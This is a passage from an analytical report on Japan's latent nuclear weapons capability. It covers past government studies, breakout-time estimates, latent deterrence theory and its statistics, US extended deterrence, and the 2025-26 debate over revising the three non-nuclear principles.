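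Takuya Kubo, head of the Defense Agency's Defense Bureau, went further in a February 1971 memorandum. He thought nuclear weapons would have little military use for such a small and crowded country, and that enemies would not believe Japan would use them. But Samuels and Schoff recount that he also wanted Japan to be able to "develop considerable nuclear armament capability at any time", so that the United States would worry about proliferation and want to keep protecting Japan. This is hedging in the full sense, because Kubo wanted the capability as a way to influence the United States, although it too was one official's proposal. The following year, the head of the same bureau told a Diet committee that his office had found no justification for nuclear weapons.

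Members of the National Defense College studied the idea of a Japanese nuclear arsenal again in 1981, when Soviet forces were the main worry. They concluded that it was not feasible, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear arsenal deemed infeasible in '81* (2004).

### The Defense Agency's study of 1995

The most detailed published study is the Japan Defense Agency's *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The agency's top civil servant, Shigeru Hatakeyama, requested it during a wider review of strategy after the Cold War. Three officials wrote the first draft, one each from the agency's research institute, the Joint Staff Council and the internal bureau. The final version is dated 27 May 1995, about two weeks after the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely.

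The drafters asked how the Soviet collapse had changed the role of nuclear weapons and whether Japan still needed American extended deterrence. They also asked what kind of nuclear option might suit Japan, and how Japan could explain it to the rest of the world. They considered three military reasons for a bomb and rejected each:

- *Deterrence by mutual destruction.* China and Russia have the territory to absorb nuclear damage, while Japan's population is concentrated in a few cities.
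- *Making up for weak conventional forces.* NATO had relied on nuclear weapons to stop a sudden attack by land, but Japan is surrounded by sea and could expect enough warning to prepare.
- *Tying in the United States.* The drafters believed that Britain and France had acquired their own weapons partly to make sure the Americans would use theirs. They thought Japan's alliance and the threats it faced were too different for this to work.

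They then considered the drawbacks. Japan would lead the destruction of the non-proliferation regime, and other countries would probably conclude from its decision that it no longer trusted the alliance. The government would also face turmoil at home and have to pay for a system to control the weapons. Reports such as The Japan Times' *Defense Agency concluded in '95 that nuclear arms aren't worth it* (2003) featured these drawbacks prominently when the study became public.

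Finally, the drafters tested their answer against three possible futures. In the mildest, the alliance and the NPT survived but some neighbours leaned towards nuclear weapons. In the worst, both collapsed and many countries sought the bomb. The third lay in between. The drafters advised against a Japanese bomb in all three, arguing that even in the worst case a trading nation would probably undermine its own survival by building one.

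Samuels and Schoff nevertheless cite the study as evidence that North Korea could cause Japan to go nuclear. They rely on one sentence of an unofficial translation, in which a North Korean bomb "is not an issue that cannot be a condition" for discussing a Japanese one. The double negative is hard to interpret, and the passage before it argues instead that Japan would hardly need a bomb to face China, Russia or North Korea. Whatever that sentence meant in Japanese, the study's broader argument does little to support building nuclear weapons.

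The study was a discussion paper, not policy. Hughes still considers it good evidence of the agency's preferences, because Hatakeyama ordered every part of the agency to join the review and encouraged free debate.

The academics, the defence college and the Defense Agency all asked whether Japan should build a bomb, and all advised against it. Their answers do not settle whether Japan was hedging, because a country that is hedging also holds off on building one. The Foreign Ministry committee and Kubo considered whether to keep the option, and both wanted to.

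### What politicians have said

Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi's government read the constitution as allowing nuclear weapons, and Kishi believed Japan needed them to have influence in the world, according to Samuels and Schoff. Several other conservative leaders, including Shigeru Yoshida, Hayato Ikeda and Yasuhiro Nakasone, privately called for a Japanese nuclear capability. One of the first members of the Atomic Energy Commission recalled that people had repeatedly pressed the commissioners to do basic research on a bomb. This suggests that some people were interested early on in more than electricity, but also that the commissioners resisted.

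Later remarks often had a foreign audience. In 2002 the opposition leader Ichiro Ozawa warned what might happen if China's military threat kept growing. "It would be so easy for us to produce nuclear warheads," he said, as quoted by Barnabie and Burnie. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Foreign Minister Taro Aso called for a public debate about nuclear weapons. He said afterwards that the most important step had been to confirm the American commitment to defend Japan, and that a visit by the US secretary of state had done this.

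After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the former defence minister Shigeru Ishiba argued for keeping commercial reactors because they would allow Japan to "produce a nuclear warhead in a short amount of time". In December 2025, a senior official told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons.

These statements show that Japanese leaders knew about the option and found it useful to mention, but they show much less about why Japan acquired the capability. Ishiba made his argument in 2011 to defend an industry that might have been about to close, so it is weak evidence of what planners wanted when they ordered the reactors decades earlier.

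### Was there a strategy?

Samuels and Schoff argue that Japan hedges deliberately, repeatedly asking the United States to confirm its protection while maintaining the basis for a weapons programme in case that protection fails. They argue that the hedge works only if people can see the connection between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which is why politicians keep mentioning it. *Japan's Very Japanese Extended Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Van de Velde, 2026) likewise describes a carefully designed strategy that reserves Japan's right to nuclear weapons. Barnabie and Burnie make the strongest claim, that senior politicians decided in the late 1960s to acquire both the material for bombs and the means to deliver them.

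The dates count against that last claim. According to Hughes, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the goal of a domestic plutonium fuel cycle in 1956, eight years before China's test and thirteen before the Foreign Ministry paper. Planners hoped that reprocessing and breeder reactors would give Japan its own energy supply, a plan that other industrial countries considered reasonable in the 1960s. Hughes therefore regards energy security as the better explanation for the programme and the latent capability largely as a by-product, though he does not rule out hedging.

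Energy policy is a weaker explanation for why Japan continued after other countries had given up on breeders. But the promises to Aomori Prefecture and the shortage of space for spent fuel could explain that even if Japan didn't want a bomb.

In a 2011 article, Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, asked whether a Japanese leader who wanted a bomb could get one. His answer depends on "veto players", people or organisations whose agreement is needed to change a policy. As Samuels and Schoff summarise the argument, Japan divided its nuclear programme among separate bureaucracies, and each acquired a veto over a bomb. The electricity companies and prefectural governors also have interests to protect. If Hymans is right, having plants and plutonium is weak evidence that a government could use them for weapons.

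Samuels and Schoff reply that opponents can't necessarily block a weapons programme. The Diet ratified the 1960 security treaty despite huge protests, and Japan later acquired fighter jets and air-to-air refuelling that earlier governments had ruled out. Some governors might welcome a weapons programme, and Shintaro Ishihara called for one while governor of Tokyo. Samuels and Schoff also calculated in 2013 that the state's research agency held about two tonnes of plutonium in Japan, so ministers might not need any from private companies. They conclude that motivation matters more than the obstacles.

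That is a good argument against an absolute veto. But most of their military examples were gradual changes, and a government that wanted a bomb because its ally had just abandoned it would be in a hurry. Veto players could make the option much less useful just by causing delay.

Albessard's 2026 paper is the most cautious about intent. He writes that a coordinated strategy at the highest levels remains impossible to prove, while the internal studies show that Japan has consistently chosen not to build a bomb. His 2022 report described Japan's latent capability as "cultivated" and used for diplomatic leverage. Both can be true if politicians used a capability that nobody had planned as a whole.

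### What evidence would settle the question

The published record contains no cabinet or budget papers in which ministers approved the Tokai or Rokkasho plants partly for their military value, which would be the best evidence of a deliberate hedge. It also doesn't show that Japan assigned anyone to maintain the option or paid for skills that had no civilian use, as a serious hedger probably would have. Samuels and Schoff themselves report that Japan lacks some of the necessary expertise and that a wide gulf separates its scientists from its defence planners.

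When civilian and military interests diverged, Japan also made three choices that a government determined to keep the shortest possible path to a bomb would have had reasons to reject. In 2006 it ended its M-V space rocket programme to save money, although some members of the Diet wanted to keep the technology for its military potential. A smaller successor followed. In 1998 Japan signed the Additional Protocol, which allows IAEA inspectors to visit suspected undeclared sites at short notice. It later gave up several hundred kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium at American request.

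Japan may still have hedged in a looser sense. Some officials wanted to preserve the potential for a bomb, leaders kept one legally possible, and the energy programme supplied most of the means without a separate military effort. The evidence supports this account better than a plan carried out over decades, but documents from the period when Japan chose to build Rokkasho could change that conclusion.

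### How long would a bomb take?

Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium, so breakout time in the narrow sense, the time needed to obtain the material for one device, is a poor measure of how close it is to a bomb. The time needed for the remaining work matters more, and that depends on what Japan was trying to build.

| Estimate | What Japan would have at the end | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
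| Six months | "Advanced nuclear weapons" | Barnabie and Burnie, 2005 |
| Up to a year | Often a single weapon | Studies surveyed by Samuels and Schoff |
| At least three to five years | A miniaturised warhead in trial production | Secret study requested by the government, 2006 |
| At least a decade | Usually a force able to survive an attack | Other studies surveyed by Samuels and Schoff |

In 1981, researchers at the defence college judged that Japan could make simple atomic bombs by itself, but would need full American help with delivery vehicles and other equipment for tactical and theatre weapons. Whether Japan was "capable" of going nuclear therefore depended on the type of weapon.

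The 2006 study, whose findings the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that December, falls between those extremes. It estimated that Japan would need at least three to five years to begin trial production of a warhead small enough for a missile. A tested design would take longer, and Japan has nowhere suitable to test one.

Building a force that could survive an attack is a much larger project, since an enemy might destroy a few weapons kept in known places before Japan could use them. Samuels and Schoff note that Japan would need reliable delivery systems, a way to command them in war, and intelligence services able to protect and hide them. A force at sea would be safer but would require new submarines. Estimates of a decade or more are plausible for such a programme, and do not contradict an estimate of one year for a single device.

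The six-month figure is harder to defend. Barnabie and Burnie apply it to advanced weapons but do not explain how Japan would complete the work in that time. Six months might be plausible for one crude device, but the claim as written conflicts with the 2006 study. The figure is best read as an estimate of how quickly Japan could demonstrate a nuclear capability if everything went well, rather than when it would have a deterrent.

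Most of these figures also leave out politics. They measure the time from a government's decision to build a bomb, assuming no interruptions. In practice, the Diet would first have to amend the Atomic Energy Basic Act. If Japan left the NPT lawfully, it would also have to wait out three months' notice, half of a six-month schedule, before it could begin manufacturing a weapon.

In 1995, the Defense Agency thought a war over Taiwan was the most likely setting for a Chinese nuclear threat against Japan, but it doubted that the fighting would last long enough for Japan to build a bomb. Even if Japan can build one quickly, the crisis that prompts the decision may end before the bomb is ready.

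### What stands in the way

Albessard's 2026 paper divides the obstacles to a Japanese bomb into technical, legal and political ones. Japan has not fully mastered several technologies essential to a weapon, and its fuel cycle is incomplete, but it could solve these problems with time and money. The legal barriers are the Basic Act and the NPT. A determined government could overcome these too, though not quickly or in secret.

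The engineers, managers and officials needed for a weapons programme may be harder to persuade, because they have spent their careers in a civilian industry and their employers depend on its peaceful reputation. According to Hughes, after North Korea's 2006 test people in the nuclear industry called even a debate about Japanese nuclear weapons irresponsible, because it might disrupt plans for reprocessing. Albessard also lists reluctance among those who would have to carry out the programme as a political obstacle.

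Japan would find it difficult to build a bomb in secret. IAEA inspections there have reportedly taken up to a third of the agency's budget, and Hughes thinks so many organisations handle nuclear material that the public would probably learn of any diversion. Barnabie and Burnie are less confident about the Rokkasho plant. They cite estimates that measurements of its plutonium would be uncertain by around 50 kg a year, or about six significant quantities. That is a reasonable worry for a plant of that size, but a whole weapons programme would be much harder to hide than missing material.

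If other countries found out about the programme, Japan would be in danger before it had a nuclear deterrent. Albessard considers it inconceivable that China, North Korea and Russia would fail to notice and retaliate. Japan might also have weakened its American protection by deciding to build its own deterrent. Japan could therefore be in the most danger while it was building the bomb, and a longer programme would prolong that danger.

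Sanctions could begin in the same period. Samuels and Schoff expect that, besides the loss of imported nuclear fuel, companies such as Hitachi and Mitsubishi could lose nuclear contracts abroad, and that Japanese firms in general might face a backlash in China and South Korea.

Barnabie and Burnie doubt that the punishment would last. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their 1998 nuclear tests, but within a few years both had closer relations with Washington than before. This supports Barnabie and Burnie's view that allies might eventually accept a Japanese bomb. But Japan might fare worse in the first few years, because it would be breaking or leaving the NPT, a treaty that India and Pakistan had never joined and on which Japan's fuel supplies partly depend.

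The public would probably object as well. In an October 1999 poll, only 7 per cent wanted an independent nuclear force if the alliance with the United States ended or lost its meaning. Narang expects an insurance hedger to decide whether to build in roughly that situation, so the poll suggests that Japan then lacked the necessary consensus. But the question was hypothetical, and the alliance was still intact. In a 2012 survey of Diet candidates, more than half said Japan should never consider its own nuclear weapons, while about a third wanted to keep the option open depending on the international situation. Albessard cites recent research suggesting that support among Japanese elites would rise significantly if South Korea acquired a bomb, though he doubts that this alone would cause Japan to build one.

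## Does a latent capability deter enemies or move allies?

A latent capability may help deter enemies and win stronger promises from an ally, but the evidence is limited. Statistical studies disagree about whether states with such a capability are attacked less often. Japan has repeatedly obtained American assurances of protection, though Washington had its own reasons to give them.

### How an unbuilt weapon might work

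Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, sets out the fullest theory in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). A deterrent threat works only if the defender can hurt the challenger and might do so, and if the challenger believes it will escape punishment by holding back. Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might meet these requirements.

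In *deterrence by proliferation*, a state deters a challenger by threatening to build a bomb, but not necessarily to use it. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, quotes an unnamed Japanese defence official who said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". The challenger's punishment is having to live with another nuclear-armed state. This threat is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear attack, but milder. It fails if the challenger thinks the state will build a bomb anyway, because the challenger then gains nothing by holding back.

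In *deterrence by delayed attack*, the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 could make a crude device within a year. Even a late nuclear attack would be terrible, so the delay matters less than it does when a state threatens only to build a bomb. But the war must last long enough for the state to build one, and its nuclear plants and specialists must survive. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear state could build a bomb in so short a war. In 1995, Japan's Defense Agency had a similar doubt about a war over Taiwan.

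*Deterrence by doubt* relies on rivals fearing that a state already has a bomb. American commanders feared this about Iraq in 1991, although Iraq had no bomb. The idea hardly applies to Japan, because international inspections leave little room for that suspicion.

A state that doubts its protector's guarantee can also hint that it will build its own nuclear weapons unless the protector does more. American guarantees are open to doubt partly because the United States is far from its allies and could stay out of a war to avoid nuclear retaliation (*Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In 1973 Spain, then outside NATO, showed Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly, according to Fuhrmann's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025).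 This pressure works only if the protector doesn't want the ally to have a bomb.

### What the threat needs, and what it risks

Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence is most likely to succeed when the state has a known enrichment or reprocessing plant, something vital is at stake, and the state can convince others that it is not already racing to build a bomb.

A country that already has a plant for making fissile material can build a weapon sooner, since countries have taken about ten years on average to start producing significant quantities. Other governments are also more aware that it could build one. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb in about the same time, but Argentina caused much more concern because it was working on fissile material and Belgium was not. A threat to build a weapon is believable when the stakes are high, but nobody had reason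 to think that Japan would go nuclear because Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in January 2006.

The third condition, restraint, matters because latency can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants. Israel bombed one in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

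Iran is the clearest recent evidence that a large enrichment programme does not reliably deter attacks, even on its own plants. In 2005 former Iranian president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that attacking Iran would be foolhardy once it had mastered the fuel cycle. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Two months earlier, Fuhrmann had written that Iran was well placed technically, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build weapons. The attack is consistent with his theory.

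A rival may also respond by building its own weapons, and a latent state can do little to stop a rival that is arming against another country. Fuhrmann thinks North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to increase South Korea's interest in a bomb. North Korea tested anyway because it was more worried about the United States.

### What the statistics show

In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could identify from 1939 to 2012. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. They also added latency to an existing statistical model of conflict from 1945 to 2000. The data had one record a year for each possible attacker and target, and the outcome was whether the attacker started a militarised dispute with the target, which can be anything from a threat of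 force to a war.

With other factors held at their averages, latent countries were nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target. The result held when the study allowed for active weapons programmes. The study counted a country as latent if it had even one working laboratory-scale plant, and it described its findings as far from definitive because a correlation could have other causes.

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached the opposite conclusion, that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used a different research design, looked at violent disputes, and found no significant link between latency and being a target. But latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. Three other researchers later used the 2015 list of plants, with one record per country per year up to 2004, and also found no protection against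 being targeted.

In his 2024 book, Fuhrmann tries to explain the disagreement by separating restrained programmes from those racing to a bomb. He uses an expanded list of about 250 plants in 33 countries. One of his tests measures how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He took pairs in which one state acquired a plant, matched them with similar pairs, and compared how voting in the two groups changed over time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between the pairs.

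After a state with a restrained programme acquired a plant, the rivals' positions moved closer by 8 to 12 per cent for at least six years. When the state was racing to build a bomb, they moved apart by 10 to 32 per cent. Fuhrmann also reports that latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies with restrained programmes eventually received more US troops.

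This is the best statistical case for latent deterrence, but voting alike at the United Nations is very different from being deterred from war. His own theory predicts that the benefits "may be small and inconsistently obtained".

### Selection and small numbers

Countries choose whether to build these plants, and their reasons may also affect their chances of conflict. Statisticians call this a selection problem. A rich country with a powerful protector can more easily afford a plant and is also a less tempting target. A threatened country may want a plant because it expects conflict, which would make latency look less useful than it is.

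Difference-in-differences does not remove the effect of other changes that happen at the same time. Japan restored diplomatic relations with China in 1972 and signed a peace treaty with it in 1978, the year after the Tokai reprocessing plant started. America's opening to China and a shared fear of the Soviet Union explain the improvement in relations much better than the plant does.

Peaceful relations may produce restraint as well as follow from it, because a government that feels safe has less reason to race to a bomb. Fuhrmann treats a programme as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build a bomb, made it a national priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to turn back. Rivals often have to guess whether these conditions hold. Another analysis tested three costly signals that a nuclear-capable state might send about its intentions, and none was related to how often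 such states were targeted. States led by former rebels were targeted significantly more often.

The number of countries is also small. A dataset of country pairs can have many thousands of rows, but all the rows for Japan depend on the same few Japanese decisions. Only nine of the 31 countries in the 2015 dataset, including Japan, had plants that were all civilian. With so few comparable cases, a change in how researchers define latency or conflict can easily change the result.

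### Is a middling capability better?

Tristan Volpe, an American political scientist, argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state can be too close to a bomb to bargain well. He studies compellence, which means getting another government to do something rather than deterring it from acting. The state has to convince the other government both that it will build a bomb if refused and that it won't if it gets what it wants. A state with too little technology can't make the threat believable, while one with too much seems bound to build the bomb even if its demands are met. Volpe therefore thinks a modest capability works best, particularly against great powers, and calls this level the "fissile material sweet spot".

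Fuhrmann agrees that reassurance is needed but thinks being technically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence. Both he and Volpe may be right, because Volpe's argument applies mainly to pressing Washington for a firmer guarantee, which is a different task from deterring a Chinese attack.

By his standard Japan has gone too far, because it has tonnes of separated plutonium. It has made up for this with unusually strong assurances. Volpe thinks such assurances become too burdensome once a state can make fissile material, but Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, a year before Tokai opened, and has accepted intrusive inspections since. These commitments help persuade others that Japan will not build a bomb, but they also weaken any threat to build one.

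### Has it restrained China or North Korea?

Some Japanese politicians think latency deters. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said it had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and another former defence minister called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. As vice-president, Joe Biden used it to press Xi Jinping to help restrain North Korea, telling him that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) ranks Japan with Germany and the Netherlands among the countries best placed to benefit from latency.

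None of this shows that an adversary changed its behavior. China keeps ships around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and North Korea has fired missiles into the Sea of Japan. Both have also expanded their nuclear arsenals. Fuhrmann could reply that the ships and missile tests are too minor for a nuclear threat to be credible, and that China and North Korea are arming mainly against the United States. That is reasonable, but it leaves only a serious attack on Japan as a test of the theory. No such attack has happened since Japan acquired its plants, but the American alliance, Japan's own forces and the sea around it could each explain that.

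China has publicly objected to Japan's plutonium. In February 2014 its foreign ministry said it was extremely concerned about the weapon-grade material Japan then held and urged Tokyo to return it to the United States. In October 2015 a Chinese ambassador criticised the whole stockpile at the United Nations. These complaints may reflect real worry, but they also let China present Japan as a threat while its own arsenal grows. North Korean state media have also cited the plutonium as proof that Japan wants a bomb. Whether or not Japan's latent capability made either government more cautious, it gave both an accusation to make against Japan.

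South Korea has mostly reacted by asking for the same rights to enrich and reprocess that Japan has. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Seoul has its own energy and security reasons for wanting them, but the request was harder to refuse because Japan already had these rights. Even a restrained programme can therefore encourage a neighbour to expand its own latent capability.

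### Has it moved Washington?

The argument that latency influences the United States relies heavily on three episodes. In all three, Washington wanted to prevent a Japanese bomb, and Japan would have had no leverage otherwise. It is hard to tell whether American officials would have given the same assurances to an ally that could not build a bomb.

The first was Johnson's private assurance to Sato in January 1965, after Sato had raised the idea of a Japanese bomb. This sequence fits the lever argument well. But Johnson had already appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons after China's test, and the United States needed its bases in Japan whatever Sato said. If capability mattered in 1965, it was Japan's general scientific and industrial strength, because Japan had no reprocessing plant and so did not yet meet Fuhrmann's main technical condition.

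The second followed North Korea's nuclear test on 9 October 2006, when the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, came to Tokyo after Aso's call for a nuclear debate. The dates weaken the case that Japan's latent capability gave it leverage, because President George W. Bush had publicly promised on the day of the test, before Aso spoke, to meet the full range of American deterrent and security commitments to Japan and South Korea. The Japanese debate may still have added urgency to Rice's visit.

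The third is the Extended Deterrence Dialogue, which the two governments began in 2010. Their foreign affairs and defence officials usually meet twice a year to discuss threats, American nuclear policy and how the allies would work together in a crisis. They hold tabletop exercises, and Japanese officials have visited American bases to see the weapons and submarines. The talks give Japan information and a chance to state its views, but the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Ministers first met specifically on extended deterrence in July 2024, and the governments announced joint guidelines that December.

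In 2010 President Barack Obama's administration wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and decided to retire a nuclear cruise missile that some Japanese officials valued, so it needed to reassure allies. Its nuclear policy review that year listed keeping allies from seeking their own nuclear weapons as one purpose of the umbrella, which supports the lever argument in general terms. But Washington agreed in the same year to set up a similar committee with South Korea, which had done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing. An ally therefore did not need plants and plutonium like Japan's to get such talks.

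South Korea's later experience suggests that open discussion of a bomb may influence Washington more than fuel-cycle plants do. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might acquire nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. That April, the United States agreed to create a Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. North Korea's growing arsenal also gave Washington a reason to act, but the timing fits deterrence by proliferation better than it did in Japan's case in 2006.

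Fuhrmann's finding about American troops is also hard to apply to Japan. US forces arrived in 1945, more than thirty years before Tokai opened, and they stay partly because Japanese bases help the United States operate across the region.

### Is latency a diplomatic lever?

In his 2022 report, Albessard described Japan's latent nuclear capability as a lever for limiting Chinese and North Korean aggressiveness and for getting Washington to strengthen its guarantees. He deliberately set aside the question of Japan's original intent.

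That fairly describes how some politicians have talked, but it describes government strategy less well. Many of the best-known remarks were personal, and official policy still rejected the bomb. Kurosaki cites bureaucratic and scientific inertia as one reason the capability persisted. Albessard himself warned in his 2026 paper against overestimating such remarks, even if they can serve as signals to adversaries and to Washington.

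Even if Japan can obtain American protection by threatening to build a bomb, the threat works only while Washington opposes a Japanese bomb. Donald Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of Japan having its own nuclear weapons, and Albessard notes an American debate about whether proliferation by some allies would serve US interests. Fuhrmann writes that the threat would lose its force in Washington if the US came to welcome a Japanese bomb. Japan might still be able to use the threat against China and North Korea.

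## Why have the principles been challenged since 2022?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived Japan's debate about nuclear weapons, and the debate moved into government when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. She has long objected to the non-introduction principle and plans to replace Japan's three main security documents before the end of 2026. As of 5 December, the government had not published the new documents. It is leaning towards keeping the three principles and adding an exception for emergencies.

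### Abe's proposal and Kishida's answer

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, former prime minister Shinzo Abe said on television that Japan should discuss NATO-style nuclear sharing. Abe had been moving away from the principles for some time. As prime minister, he left them out of his 2015 speech at the Hiroshima ceremony, according to a post on a Japanese politics blog, *Non-nuclear Three Principles Divide LDP and JIP* (2026).

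Under NATO's arrangement, the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries. American troops guard the bombs and control the codes needed to arm them. In a war, if the American president gave the order, pilots from the host country could drop them from their own aircraft. The allies also discuss nuclear policy and planning. A host government can refuse to take part in an attack, but it cannot use the bombs on its own.

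Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who represented Hiroshima in the Diet, rejected the idea the next day as incompatible with the three principles. In its National Security Strategy of December 2022, his government reaffirmed the principles and instead strengthened Japan's conventional forces with "counterstrike" missiles that could hit an attacker's territory. Albessard reports that the first upgraded Type 12 missiles, with an expected range of over 1,000 km, reached a base in Kumamoto in March 2026.

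The threats that worried Kishida's government have since grown. Japanese officials fear that a larger Chinese arsenal could deter the United States from intervening in a regional war, which might encourage China to start one. In 2022, North Korea adopted a doctrine that allows it to use nuclear weapons first. Donald Trump's return to power in 2025 raised further doubts about American protection. Albessard notes that the American security strategy of November 2025 omitted North Korea's denuclearisation, and that talk of a "G2" of the United States and China also caused concern in Tokyo.

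### Takaichi's review

In a 2024 book, Takaichi argued that the non-introduction principle was not "realistic" for a country that depended on American nuclear deterrence. When she became prime minister in October 2025, the LDP had just lost its long-standing coalition partner, Komeito, which was cautious about military policy. Its new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, was more willing than the LDP to question the principles in public.

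That November, Takaichi declined to confirm that the revised strategy would keep the principles unchanged, which angered survivors' organisations. In December an official who advised her on security told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Yoshihiko Noda, then leader of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, called on her to replace the official. The government responded by reaffirming the principles.

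The LDP won a landslide in the February 2026 lower house election. The campaign was mostly about the economy, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted the principles changed. But it made the government's other defence plans much easier to pass.

Both ruling parties submitted proposals for the new documents in June. The LDP's proposal left out the three principles, while the Japan Innovation Party's proposal called for a "realistic" examination of non-introduction and for talks with Washington on making extended deterrence more effective. In August the Mainichi Shimbun reported that the prime minister's office had asked the smaller party to "go further" than the LDP could. According to the newspaper, its leaders had discussed the wording in private with Kazuhisa Shimada, a former senior defence ministry official, and adopted his suggestions almost unchanged. The report relies on unnamed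 members of the party, who may have wanted to share responsibility for an unpopular idea. If they are right, Takaichi's office helped create the outside pressure it is now responding to.

Prime Minister Takaichi's own statements changed more slowly. On 9 August, a reporter in Nagasaki asked whether she was firmly committed to the principles, after Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi had upset survivors by raising the subject of nuclear weapons in July. She answered that the government "continues to uphold the Three Non-Nuclear Principles as a fundamental policy", according to the official transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press*. But she would not discuss the wording of the documents.

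On 14 October she told the lower house budget committee that there was room to consider how the policy was expressed. Akira Kawasaki (2026), a disarmament campaigner, points out in his newsletter *非核三原則と原潜* that she has ruled out both a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing. He concludes that the only open question is whether to allow port calls by American ships carrying nuclear weapons.

### What the new documents are expected to say

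The three documents are the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026) reports that the government will probably revise them in mid- to late December. An expert panel is due to hold its last meeting as early as 7 December and then submit its advice to Takaichi. In its draft, the panel calls on Japan to maintain the "basic philosophy" of the three principles, which is looser than the 2022 strategy's promise that the policy would not change.

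In *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), Jiji Press reports that the government wants to include in the strategy the substance of Katsuya Okada's 2010 statement that a future cabinet might have to allow a nuclear-armed ship into port in an emergency. Every cabinet since then, including Takaichi's, has accepted that position. Adding it to the strategy would turn an answer given in a Diet committee into a cabinet decision about national policy.

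Okada spoke only of temporary port calls, whereas Jiji describes the planned exception as allowing nuclear weapons to enter Japan in emergencies. That could also cover weapons carried by aircraft or stored on land. A senior official told reporters that Japan could not keep referring to the "Okada answer" forever and that the government wanted its own words, according to Nagasaki Culture Telecasting (2026), a local broadcaster. If the new text leaves out "temporary" or "port call", it will go further than Okada did.

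The LDP has not settled whether to make an exception to the three non-nuclear principles. Several members of its security commission were wary of one at a meeting on 1 December, TV Asahi reported. The government is also considering deleting a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to the Asahi Shimbun. An official told the newspaper that the passage dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited a government that wanted to export more weapons. The deletion would not directly affect nuclear policy, but some people in the ruling party worry that it would make the government look careless about the principles.

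Most of the revision concerns conventional defence. *(Update) Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026), also from Jiji, says the documents will emphasise the ability to make an invader's losses too high, weapons production in peacetime, and warfare with drones and AI. The government has proposed spending almost 60 trillion yen on defence over five years, and the coalition parties agreed on 1 December that this was not enough.

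### The new American cruise missile

Supporters of changing the principles often cite the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N), which the US Navy does not yet have. It would fly at low altitude from an attack submarine to a target on land. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept the programme going. Albessard expects deployment by 2034, while the Mainichi Shimbun gives a date after 2032 and an estimated range of 2,000 to 2,500 km.

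The missile is a problem for Japan because it would be carried by attack submarines, which regularly call at Yokosuka and other Japanese bases. These submarines hunt ships and other submarines, and they have carried only conventional weapons since the early 1990s. American ballistic-missile submarines already carry nuclear weapons, but they patrol the open ocean and do not normally visit Japanese ports. If some attack submarines carry nuclear missiles again, and the US government refuses to say which, every visit will raise the question the two governments avoided during the Cold War, of whether a visiting vessel has nuclear weapons on board.

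The Navy could send only submarines without the missile to Japan, which would leave fewer available to visit, or have the others unload it first, which would take them away from their patrols. Either rule would also conflict with the American policy of not disclosing which vessels carry nuclear weapons. The missile would still be useful without access to Japanese ports, because its estimated range would cover much of eastern China from waters near Japan.

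### Port calls and the "2.5 principles"

An internal LDP report in 2011 recommended "2.5 principles", under which Japan would still refuse to have nuclear weapons based on its territory but would let American submarines carrying them enter its ports. Takaichi has long wanted to revise the non-introduction principle, and the Japan Innovation Party asked for much the same in June. Some politicians also point to an American ballistic-missile submarine's highly public visit to South Korea in July 2023. They argue that similar visits to Japan would show China and North Korea that the United States was committed to defending Japan.

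Some former commanders of Japan's armed forces would go further than port calls. In a 2025 Sasakawa Peace Foundation report, which Albessard cites, they recommended letting American aircraft carry nuclear weapons through Japanese airspace and letting such aircraft be stationed in Japan.

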